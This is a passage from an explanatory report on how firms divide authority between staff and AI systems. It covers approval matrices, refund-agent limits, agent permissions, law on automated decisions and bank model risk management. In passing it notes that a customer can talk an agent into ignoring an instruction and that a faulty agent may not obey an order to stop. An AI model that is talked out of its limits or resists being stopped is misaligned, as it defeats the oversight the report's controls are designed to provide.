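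- If it is worth only 60% as much, the firm gets 57.5% with the employee in charge and 65% with the AI in charge.

The two arrangements are equally good at 75%. A firm with well-aligned staff should leave the decision to them, even though this AI never makes choices against the firm's interests. These figures assume that effort falls steeply as the AI improves.

Athey and colleagues sort the possible arrangements into four types. "Replacement" AI is good enough to decide alone. "Augmentation" AI advises staff, who keep the decision and whose effort hardly drops as the AI improves. "Unreliable" AI makes the decision, but the firm deliberately keeps it weaker than it could be so that staff stay alert. "Antagonistic" AI leaves the decision with staff but proposes things they dislike, which gives them a reason to do their own research.

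Athey gave Miller (2020) a plausible example of the last type. Some hiring managers prefer people who look like them. An AI trained on their past choices will copy that preference, so the managers can put in less effort. An AI trained without the bias will recommend other candidates, and the managers must then read all the applications if they want to argue for their favourites. They work harder, but partly to defend a bias. Letting the AI overrule them would reduce both the bias and their motivation. Athey and colleagues offer no data on how often firms face this choice, and a firm that knowingly annoyed its managers might lose some of them.

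Effort can also fall while staff keep every formal right to decide. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who chooses between accepting the AI's answer and working the problem out alone. Because working it out takes effort, even someone more accurate than the AI may sensibly accept its answer. If a loan officer would be right on 95% of files and the system on 92%, half an hour's work on a file raises the chance of a correct decision by three percentage points, and the officer may not personally benefit. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions. A bank that tried this would have to monitor how often officers wrongly overruled the system, because a badly designed bonus would reward them for disagreeing whether or not they were right.

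### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

When a committee approves an AI system, it relies on what it knows at the time. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, instead resets the AI's share of authority at every decision. The firm acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and a fallback from a method it has already tested. If the AI recommends holding 60% of a fund in shares, the fallback is 40%, and the AI's weight is a quarter, the fund holds 45% in shares.

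The AI's weight in a decision falls as a risk score rises. Dixon calculates the score by multiplying how uncertain the firm is about current conditions, how unstable its view has been, and how bad the consequences might be. A cautious firm can give the AI less authority by raising the penalty attached to the score, without changing the AI. The AI's stated confidence does not directly affect the weight. Ahuja's results support this caution, because on summaries of long documents, the models' stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A firm can use stated confidence to choose which cases to review, but only after checking it against outcomes.

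Dixon compared this adaptive policy with five simpler ones in simulations. When the AI was persistently poor, a simple policy that quickly moved decisions back towards the fallback scored highest. When the AI was fragile, improving or good, the adaptive policy scored highest. However, the score rises with useful AI input and falls when AI is given authority in risky conditions, which is close to what the adaptive policy is designed to maximise. Dixon also replayed historical market data, but did not observe any firm using the method.

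The weighted average suits investment better than lending, since a bank must either approve or refuse a loan application. The bank could instead adjust the size of loan the system can approve. The system might start with loans under £5,000, rise to £10,000 after a year of good results and drop to £2,000 if defaults climb. The bank would need someone with the authority to lower the limit quickly and a reason to do it while profits still look healthy.

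### Where the law limits the choice

EU law limits which decisions firms can automate. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the decision. The right belongs to individuals, so it would protect a baker who is a sole trader but not a bakery set up as a limited company.

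After the SCHUFA judgment, firms can no longer avoid the EU's limits on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever a credit score implies. That case concerned an outside agency's score, but a bank whose officers nearly always follow its own model would be unwise to rely on their approval to avoid those limits.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) later welcomed a draft from member states that appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with the European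 Parliament come next. Firms must follow the existing article until those talks result in a new law.

Britain has already relaxed its limits on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let firms automate significant decisions on most legal grounds, provided they tell people, let them challenge the result and offer human intervention. The stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so a decision would still count as solely automated if an officer clicked "approve" without reading it.

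The EU's AI Act adds duties for firms that use AI in areas it lists as high-risk, which include employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. These firms, which the Act calls deployers, must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and inform the people it affects. A bank can still automate lending under these rules, but it must have staff oversee the system.

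Those duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 gave businesses more time (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The rules for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated by its research service in October 2026).

In the United States, the rules vary by state and by type of decision. California's privacy regulator has written rules for technology that wholly or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including those on lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. Firms that use it must notify people and, with exceptions, let them opt out. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

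Health insurers face some of the firmest limits on which decisions they can automate. In California, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or reduce care because it isn't medically necessary. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such adverse decisions, even in part. Both laws leave room for software to approve treatment. Because denials still require paid staff, insurers have a financial incentive to automate approvals instead.

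| Law | What a firm must do or avoid | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Meet an exception before fully automating a significant decision about a person | In force; changes under negotiation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Provide safeguards; meet stricter conditions for sensitive data | In force since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Provide competent oversight, monitoring, logs and notice | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
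| California privacy rules | Give notice and, with exceptions, an opt-out | Compliance due from 1 January 2027 |
| California health insurance law | Leave refusals on medical grounds to health professionals | In force since January 2025 |
| Texas health insurance law | Keep automated systems out of adverse decisions | In force since September 2025 |

### What drives the choice in practice

Many firms set a target for using AI before they consider whether to automate a particular decision, although their forms, criteria and calculations suggest the opposite order. Telstra, for example, set a goal of using AI to improve all its key business processes by 2025, and met it. The Human Technology Institute says the target spurred business units to act. Teams still had to justify each project, and a process can use AI without giving it any decisions. But a manager who needed some AI in every key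 process by a deadline could no longer treat whether to use it as an open question.

Other AI systems arrive inside software the firm already uses. In 2024 Telstra was still working out how to handle AI components in broader software packages. Staff have to notice a new AI system before they can register it, and a software update may not look like one. If the supplier ships an "auto-approve" setting switched on, the firm may adopt the supplier's division of authority without discussing it. General-purpose assistants are also hard to review. More than 18,000 Telstra employees have completed the training required for Microsoft's Copilot, and no committee could review everything they ask it. The company is moving towards approving types of use in advance.

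Committees can also look at the wrong evidence. Ahuja compared a demonstration (one correct run on one document) with a stricter test of whether a tool was accurate, consistent, traceable and able to detect its own mistakes. Of 72 set-ups, 57 passed the demonstration and 32 passed the stricter test. When asked whether two sets of accounts matched, one model was right about as often as chance, so it could often look competent, but it was much worse at giving the size of the difference.

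But fear of liability discourages firms from automating. Freshfields reports the Mills Review's view that a financial firm will probably require a person to confirm each step if it can't establish who would pay for a loss caused by another company's agent. The firm could want this confirmation as proof of who authorised the payment, even if it catches few errors and fails the cost rule.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shows what can happen when cost dominates the decision to automate. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, including refunds and disputes, and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had weighed too heavily in how the company organised the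 work and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person.

Klarna kept its AI assistant and changed how customers reach a person, though news reports often call the change a reversal. Late in 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. The early satisfaction scores were probably accurate as averages, but an average over millions of simple delivery questions can stay high even when the few customers with complicated disputes have a miserable experience. Those customers are the ones a person can help most.

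Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged its call volumes. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not properly considered all the relevant facts, and said the jobs were not redundant.

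Such cases are a skewed sample. The public heard about Klarna because its chief executive talks freely to reporters, and about Commonwealth Bank because a union took up the dispute. Firms that quietly rehire, or whose automation works well, seldom make the news, so nobody can estimate from these two cases how often firms regret automating. Still, Commonwealth Bank missed something ordinary when it decided to cut the jobs of the staff answering its phones, who knew that the queues were getting longer.

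## How does an approval matrix divide work between staff and AI?

A firm that gives part of a job to an AI system has to write down where the system's authority ends. Most firms already have documents that do this for people. The simplest is a list of monetary limits. For example, a team leader might approve spending up to £1,000, a department head up to £20,000 and the finance director anything larger. An approval matrix extends the list to decisions with no obvious price, such as hiring someone or closing a customer's account.

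For each task around a decision, a RACI chart names who is responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for the result), consulted beforehand and informed afterwards. By convention, each task has only one accountable person. An AI system can do the work but cannot answer for the result, so the accountable column needs a person's name.

PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, divides the work on one of its AI systems in much the same way, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The system's three agents draft the research sections of internal reports. The owner of the use case is accountable for responsible use, a technology risk team advises on controls, and the firm's AI Factory unit builds and monitors the system. Staff must review and approve a draft before relying on it. These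 roles include no spending limits, which suits a system that only writes drafts. A firm whose system spends money also needs an approval matrix.

Separation of duties stops any one person from controlling a whole transaction. An employee who could register a supplier, approve its invoice and send the payment could pay a fake company. Banks apply this to single payments by having one person enter a transaction and another approve it, and their software rejects the payment if the two user names match. The rule works because two people are less likely to make the same mistake or join the same fraud than one person is to do either alone. Two copies of one AI model offer much less protection, since a message that misleads the first will probably mislead the second.

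### A matrix for refunds

Suppose the bakery's bank gives an AI agent the job of handling customers who complain about wrong charges. Its first matrix might look like this:

| Decision | AI agent | Customer service staff | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of £50 or less | Decides and pays | Check a sample afterwards | Reviews the weekly total |
| Refund above £50, up to £500 | Proposes | Approve or refuse | Reviews the weekly total |
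| Refund above £500 | Gathers the file and passes it on | Add missing facts | Decides |
| Closing an account | Has no access | Propose | Decides |

The matrix lets a customer collect £490 through ten claims of £49 without the approval from a person that a single £490 claim would need. Employees have long split purchases to stay under their own limits, and the usual remedy is a cumulative limit. If the bank lets the agent pay each customer no more than £100 in any 30 days, the first two claims go through, for £98, and the third goes to staff.

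That limit does not prevent a fault that makes the agent pay everyone who asks. At 2,000 conversations a day and £49 each, such a fault would cost £98,000 a day. A daily cap of £5,000 on the agent as a whole would stop it after 102 refunds. But if the bank really has overcharged thousands of customers, the agent will hit the cap by mid-morning and valid refunds will wait. Somebody needs the right to raise the cap for a day, and that right should have its own row in the matrix.

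Another gap favours the bank, so it is easier to miss. The limits apply only to money paid out, so the agent could refuse a £5,000 claim without asking anyone. It could also offer £50 to a customer who is owed £80 and close the complaint before a person looks at it. The bank can fix both problems by choosing the matrix row based on the amount the customer claims and by sending refusals of claims above £50 to staff.

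### Matrices that companies have published

Dayos, which sells workplace automation, uses its own AI agent to handle its employees' IT requests, and IMDA has published the company's approval matrix. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and waits for an engineer to approve the repair. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and changes to permissions.

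Some of these boundaries look hard to apply. Granting an access request is close to changing permissions, since it changes what a person can see, yet the two are at opposite ends of the matrix. Dayos treats every action in the lowest tier as reversible, but withdrawing someone's access later does not bring back the files they copied. The agent also judges how urgent and complex each ticket is, so misreading a ticket could give it authority that Dayos never intended. The case study reports that Dayos saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it does not report an error rate.

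Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has had to decide how long approvals last for its coding agent, CodeBuddy, a detail that lists of spending limits often omit. By default, CodeBuddy can read files without asking. Permission from an engineer to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier, CodeBuddy asks again. Users and organisations can loosen the defaults on low-risk projects to avoid constant prompts.

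Lasting approvals would be riskier at the bakery's bank. A clerk who is tired of approving £60 refunds for late card deliveries might click "always allow". That would change the matrix without the manager knowing, by raising the agent's limit for those complaints to at least £60. The bank could let staff approve only single refunds and let only the manager change the rules.

A firm can also give its agents no formal authority. At Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, agents draft memos on where a customer's wealth came from. The agents run only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and people make all decisions on credit and on accepting customers. The agents may still have some real authority, because a reviewer who reads a tidy memo may not open the tax returns behind it.

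### From a written rule to a working limit

A written limit does not restrain software unless other software enforces it. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, discusses an example from earlier research in which a treasurer may pay invoices but needs a department head's consent above $500. The finance manual might state this rule while the payment system still has a $5,000 limit set years ago. A careful treasurer would still ask for consent above $500. Shariff argues that people's judgement has long made up for such mismatches, and that using AI agents removes that judgement. The paper proposes a score for the gap between documented and practised authority, but Shariff has not yet tested it in a company.

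To close that gap, the bank would first give the refund agent its own identity, with an account in the bank's systems that is separate from any employee's and a named person or department responsible for it. IMDA also recommends keeping a central register of agents, which helps a firm notice those it no longer needs, and recording whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular user.

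The bank then gives that account only the permissions the agent needs, which are to read transactions and complaints and to create refunds. The agent never has to close an account, so the bank leaves that function out. Writing "never close an account" in the agent's instructions would be weaker, because a language model can misread an instruction and a customer can sometimes talk it into ignoring one. IMDA likewise prefers limits that the surrounding system enforces. These limits matter even more for agents that operate a screen as a person would, since they can press any button available to their login.

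The payment system should also enforce spending caps, because an agent that keeps its own running total may miscount or restart from zero in each new conversation. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, built strict controls for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow.

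Even that cap allows some errors. Terminal 3 sets it at total base salary plus a margin. If salaries come to £200,000 and the margin is 5%, the agent could overpay by £10,000 without exceeding the cap. It could also swap two employees' pay without changing the total, so the firm still has to check that each payment goes to the right person and account.

For refunds between £50 and £500, the bank has to design an approval prompt, which IMDA advises keeping short, with the risk made clear and useful facts such as a confidence score included. The customer's recent refunds would probably help the clerk more than a confidence score, because the models in Ahuja's tests were poor at judging their own answers on long documents. The approval should cover one customer and one amount, so that it lapses if the agent changes either. The bank must also decide what happens when nobody answers. IMDA recommends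 that systems deny an action when the approver is unreachable or when no policy covers it. For a refund, that should mean holding the claim open, so that the customer doesn't lose money because no clerk was available.

The payment system then logs each refund with the agent's identity, the limit at the time and the name of anyone who approved it. The agent should not be able to edit this log. Terminal 3 records blocked actions as well as completed ones. This is useful because an agent that tries to exceed its limit 40 times in a day probably has a fault, even if every attempt is blocked.

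Finally, the bank needs a procedure for stopping the agent and a named person who owns it. The shift supervisor should be able to stop all refunds overnight without an executive's approval, but only the head of customer service should be able to restart them. The procedure should withdraw the agent's access, because a faulty agent may not obey an instruction to stop. The owner also needs a list of half-finished refunds, or some customers will be paid twice and others not at all.

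Shariff argues that agents move power within a firm towards the people who set their goals and permissions. An engineer who can raise an agent's refund limit from £50 to £500 can take hundreds of approvals away from staff, even with no formal authority over refunds. Separation of duties therefore has to cover these settings too, so that one person proposes a change to a limit and another approves it.

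### Borrowed access and passed-on work

Letting an agent use an employee's login is often the quickest way to get it working, but it undoes most of the controls above. The agent gains all of the employee's rights, so if the employee can approve refunds of £500, the agent can too. The log shows the employee's name on every payment, so an investigator can't tell which ones the employee made. The rule that one person enters a refund and another approves it can also fail. If the agent does both using two clerks' logins, the software finds two different names and releases the money, although no second person has looked at the refund.

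As a rule of thumb, IMDA suggests that an employee should not be able to give an agent more authority than the employee has. This is an upper limit, and most agents need far less. For example, a branch manager who wants help sorting complaints has no reason to give the agent the right to approve loans.

Sharing one agent among many employees creates the reverse problem, because an employee may get information through the agent that they could not access directly. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test its internal assistant for such leaks. Knovel used seven user accounts and four areas of the business, and asked questions that came close to restricted topics, such as a property employee asking about a hotel's quarterly revenue. It then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. IMDA notes that most login systems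 are designed for one person per account and work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different rights.

A similar problem arises when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the refund agent can pay up to £50 but can send requests to a payments agent with a £5,000 limit. If the payments agent checks only its own limit, the refund agent can get a £300 refund paid by requesting it. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, because a program with more authority misuses it on behalf of one with less. The payments agent should apply the limit of whoever started the request. IMDA recommends that an agent's authority should generally expire after a set time or session and should not be transferable.

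Caps also have to cover work that an agent delegates. If the refund agent can start ten helper agents, each with its own daily cap of £5,000, together they can pay out £50,000 a day, so they need to share one cap. Bans can also fail when another system acts on what the agent does. The refund agent has no access to account closures, but if it can flag a customer for fraud and another system automatically closes flagged accounts, it can in effect close an account. To find such routes, the bank has to trace what happens after each action, including in systems that other departments run.

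The pharmaceutical company MSD avoids part of this problem by limiting the agents that come with software it buys to acting only inside their own supplier's product by default. This is somewhat less convenient, since an agent in one product can't finish a job in another, but MSD doesn't have to work out in advance how every pair of agents might combine their permissions.

### Official guidance on agents

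Singapore's framework is the most detailed official guide to these questions so far. The government launched it at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

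The UK regulators' survey ranked agents only by how freely they work, but IMDA also considers an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do. IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or out of the ordinary. It lists making payments as irreversible, so on a strict reading even the £50 refunds would need approval, but elsewhere it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The framework doesn't suggest an amount, and a single figure is unlikely to suit both a corner shop and a bank.

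British guidance is newer and gives less detail on how to build the controls. On 24 November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a firm must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create and which controls those risks require, in real time and under stress. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if a supplier built the system. O'Hanlon (2026) adds in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits to protect consumers.

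The FCA also asks firms to prepare for their customers' own agents. According to Albu, firms should work out how to recognise such an agent, what its owner has consented to, what it may do, and whether to accept payments it instructs. Few approval matrices written for employees would cover this. A customer's agent could file claims of £49 all day at almost no cost, which makes the cumulative limit more important. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the Mills Review expects customers to give their agents revocable mandates with set limits. The bank would then have to check both agents' limits, because its own agent might be authorised to make a payment that the customer's agent is not authorised to accept.

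### The executive who answers for the result

At a British bank, a senior executive is also accountable for the work that the matrix divides between staff and AI. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each such executive has a written statement of responsibilities, which may cover AI without mentioning it. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* gives the example of a chief finance officer who is responsible for the firm's regulatory returns, and therefore for the reliability of any AI that helps produce them.

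An executive is liable for a mistake only if the regulator shows that the firm broke a rule in the executive's area and that the executive failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. If the refund agent wrongly refused 3,000 customers, the FCA could ask the executive in charge of customer service who set the limits, what tests the bank ran and when anyone last looked at the refusals. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, thinks a senior manager would be unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to the colleagues in charge of IT systems or risk management. It adds that widespread use of AI could trigger the duties of many senior managers at once.

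HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry consider it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand. According to Aveni, a software vendor, Sheldon Mills asked an FCA audience what reasonable steps would look like for a model that updates weekly, contains parts the firm does not control or changes its behaviour when new data arrives. Employees can also behave unpredictably, but a supplier's update to a model can change overnight how a firm treats every customer.

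PA Consulting replies that the regime has never required senior managers to do everything personally, and already handles delegation, outsourcing and complex technology. An executive can't inspect the thoughts of 500 clerks either, but can limit their payments and check their work. The Mills Review also identifies a benefit in personal accountability. A&O Shearman reports that firms racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of doing business. A personally accountable executive has a reason to resist that.

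Much of this dispute is about what the FCA will accept as reasonable steps, which it has been slow to explain. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised regulators' "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The committee's report quoted the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals were "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI, but Aveni (2026) points to the lack of detail about what they had to do. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice, covering governance and accountability. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), an analysis by Latham & Watkins, advises firms to compare their own uses of AI with these examples. But Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports Rundle's view that the examples do little to clarify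 what the regulator expects.

The complaint of unfairness would be justified if reasonable steps meant explaining why a model refused a particular customer, because few executives could do that. It is much weaker if they mean setting limits, testing after each update, watching the results and being ready to stop the agent, all of which an executive can do without seeing inside the model. An executive can also decline to use a supplier that changes its product without notice. With the £5,000 daily cap, the executive knows the most that the refund agent can wrongly pay out in a day. Wrongful refusals have no such cap, so the executive would need to have someone read a sample of them.

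## How do banks decide whether a model may be used?

Banks decide whether a model may be used through model risk management, their process for listing, testing, approving and monitoring quantitative models. They need this process because an approval matrix can limit what a credit model decides but doesn't show whether the model's answers are good. Model risk management gives a few employees the right to keep a model out of use however much the business wants it, a right that most approval matrices leave out.

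The current US guide to this process is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The guidance leaves the details to each bank, so procedures vary.

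### One model from start to finish

Imagine that the bakery's bank wants a new model to estimate each small business's chance of defaulting within 12 months. A large bank might take the model through these steps:

| Step | What the bank does | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists its purpose, owner, data and the systems that use its scores | IT staff, who can refuse to connect an unlisted model |
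| Risk tier | Rates how much harm it could do | The model risk team, which can hold it back until it has the right tier |
| Development | Builds it, tests it and records the choices made | The head of lending, who can drop the project |
| Validation | Has independent specialists test it | The validators, who can reject it or demand changes |
| Approval | Sets permitted uses, limits and an expiry date | The risk committee, which can refuse it |
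| Monitoring | Compares forecasts with results | The head of model risk, who can suspend it |
| Change | Reviews alterations before they go live | The validators, who can block the new version |
| Retirement | Switches it off and keeps its records | The model's owner, once other users of the scores have a replacement |

A model's tier determines how much testing it gets. Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's business decisions. A model that decides on £200 million of loans a year would rank high. The bank may do little more with an immaterial model than keep it on the list and check whether it has become material. A team in a hurry therefore has a reason to describe its model as immaterial, and someone outside the team should set the tier.

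The lending team builds its model from 40,000 loans the bank made between 2019 and 2023. It tests the model on loans it held back from those years, then on 2,000 loans from 2024, because a model can fit one period well and fail in the next. It also records the model's known weaknesses. The largest is that the data cover only businesses the bank lent to, so the team can't tell how many of the refused businesses would have repaid.

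Validators first examine the model's design. They might ask why it treats a fall in sales as a sign of trouble when the cause could be roadworks. They then compare its forecasts with results. If the model gave the 2,000 loans from 2024 an average default chance of 3%, it forecast 60 defaults. The actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 7.6, so anything from 45 to 75 would be unremarkable. If 84 businesses defaulted, the model probably underestimates the risk, although a local recession could also cause many defaults at once. If the model still ranks borrowers in the right order, the developers can raise its estimates by about 40% and resubmit it.

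The risk committee might then approve the model for one year, for loans of up to £50,000 to businesses with at least two years of accounts. The bakery qualifies, but a café that opened in the spring doesn't, because nobody has tested the model on businesses like it. SR 26-2 accepts that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation ends, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. Such an exception needs an end date so that it doesn't become routine.

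Defaults take months to appear, so the bank also watches for changes in who applies. A common measure is the population stability index. For each score band, the bank takes the share of applicants now (*a*) and the share when it built the model (*e*), and calculates (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*). The index is the sum across all bands. If high-risk applicants have gone from 20% to 35%, medium-risk from 50% to 45% and low-risk from 30% to 20%, the index is 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 calls for a serious review. At 0.13, the head of model risk would look for the cause. The bank can realistically suspend the model only if it still has enough loan officers to take over the applications the model handles.

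A developer could avoid a new validation by splitting one large change into ten small ones, so validators need to compare each new version with the last one they tested in full. Retiring a model can be slow because the finance department may still use its old scores to estimate losses on five-year loans, and the bank must be able to explain a refusal if a rejected applicant complains.

Internal auditors, the third line of defense, check whether the required steps took place, whether the validators' tests were rigorous and whether anyone acted on the findings. They don't usually repeat the tests.

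### Effective challenge

A right to reject a model has little effect if nobody dares to use it. SR 11-7, the American guidance from 2011 to 2026, addressed this through "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. This depended on their incentives, competence and influence. SR 26-2 keeps the idea and describes people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective and the standing to get it changed.

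Two weeks before a model's launch, a validator might find 84 defaults where the model forecast 60. If the validator reports to the head of lending and shares a bonus for launching on time, the validator has formal authority to reject the model but little real authority. Independence alone isn't enough. A senior validator who has only worked with simple statistical models may miss a fault in a neural network, and a junior one may find the fault but fail to persuade the committee.

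SR 26-2 says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on the organisation chart. This suits a bank with three modellers who check one another's work. But it also makes weak challenge harder to spot, because an examiner has to read the validation reports to judge rigour, whereas checking an organisation chart takes minutes. A quicker clue is how often validators reject or restrict models. If a team has approved 60 models in a row without conditions, either the developers are excellent or the team has stopped challenging them.

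### When staff overrule the score

Once the model is in use, the bank sets a cut-off to reject any business whose chance of default is above 10%. In six months, 1,200 applicants fail the cut-off, and loan officers approve 96 of them anyway. Lenders call these approvals low-side overrides. The override rate is 8% (96 ÷ 1,200), which exceeds the 5% (60 approvals) allowed by the bank's policy.

The bank first checks how it calculated the override rate, because lenders do this in different ways. If 4,000 businesses applied, the same 96 approvals are only 2.4% of all applications. The bank also considers chance, which is a poor explanation here because the count would rarely exceed 75 if officers overrode 5% of rejections on average.

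The officers' reasons are more informative. Perhaps they cited roadworks in one town in 41 cases and an owner's guarantee, which the model ignores, in 22. In the other 33 they wrote only "valued customer". The bank can deal with the roadworks cases by adding a question to its application form, and without them the rate would be 4.6%, which is within policy. The guarantees may justify a change to the model. The 33 unexplained approvals are the most worrying, because officers may be doing favours. If they mostly favour people like themselves, the bank may also be breaking discrimination law.

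A limit on overrides protects the bank but also restricts staff. If 5% is a hard limit, officers who reach it must refuse any other deserving applicant the model rejects, whatever they know about the business. If exceeding 5% only triggers a review, officers keep their authority to override the model. An override rate near zero also warrants review, since officers may have stopped reading the files.

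Later defaults give some evidence of whether the officers or the model judged better. If each repaid loan earns the bank £2,000 and each default costs it £18,000, the bank breaks even at a default rate of 10%. The model predicted an average default rate of 14% for the 96 businesses, or about 13 defaults.

| Defaults among the 96 | Default rate | Profit or loss | Who probably judged better |
|---|---|---|---|
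| 5 | 5.2% | £92,000 profit | The officers |
| 10 | 10.4% | £8,000 loss | Too close to tell |
| 15 | 15.6% | £108,000 loss | The model |

With ten defaults, the officers' choices did better than the model forecast but still lost money. Five defaults would be strong evidence against the model's forecast, because a true default rate of 14% would produce five or fewer only about once in 200 times. It would be weaker evidence that such loans are profitable, because a true default rate of 10% would produce five or fewer about 7% of the time.

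Even a clear result applies only to those 96 businesses. The officers picked them as the most promising, so their success doesn't mean that the other 1,104 deserved loans. The officers may also have lent less than the applicants wanted, which reduces losses without showing better judgement about who will repay. When an officer refuses a business that the model passed, the bank never finds out whether it would have repaid. The bank could learn more by lending to a random sample of rejected applicants, but if 20% of them defaulted, a test of 50 loans would lose about £100,000.

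SR 11-7 advised banks to track how overrides turned out. It said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, could mean the model needed rebuilding. SR 26-2 doesn't mention overrides, but it advises banks to compare a model's output with real outcomes, which leads to much the same check.

### How the American guidance changed

The Fed and the OCC issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. Bowman (2026), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that supervisors had since stretched it beyond its original purpose. Six months before it was replaced, however, CBA (2025), a trade association for American retail banks, called it an effective foundation even for AI, but asked regulators to clarify it.

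The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April. The OCC's matching bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13, 2026), also withdrew an examiners' handbook on model risk and 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

SR 26-2 defines a model more narrowly than SR 11-7 did. SR 11-7 covered quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. SR 26-2 covers only complex methods and drops "mathematical" from the list of theories. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that aren't based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

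The bank's default score clearly qualifies as a model. The cut-off that refuses anyone above 10% is harder to classify, although the bank uses it to turn scores into loan decisions. A bank that calculated the 10% from expected profits has some economic theory behind its rule, while a bank that copied a competitor's cut-off may have none.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if it relies heavily on complex models. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

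The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers other AI, such as a machine-learning credit score. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance. But the accountancy firm KPMG explains that they can still criticise a bank when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

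### Flexibility or a gap?

The American Bankers Association welcomed the change. Its president, Rob Nichols, thanked the agencies for "necessary, practical and actionable updates" and pointed out that the old guidance came before major advances in technology (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Because of the exclusion, banks do not have to put a chatbot through tests designed for default forecasts. Bowman expects banks' other risk management practices to support generative and agentic AI in ways that encourage innovation.

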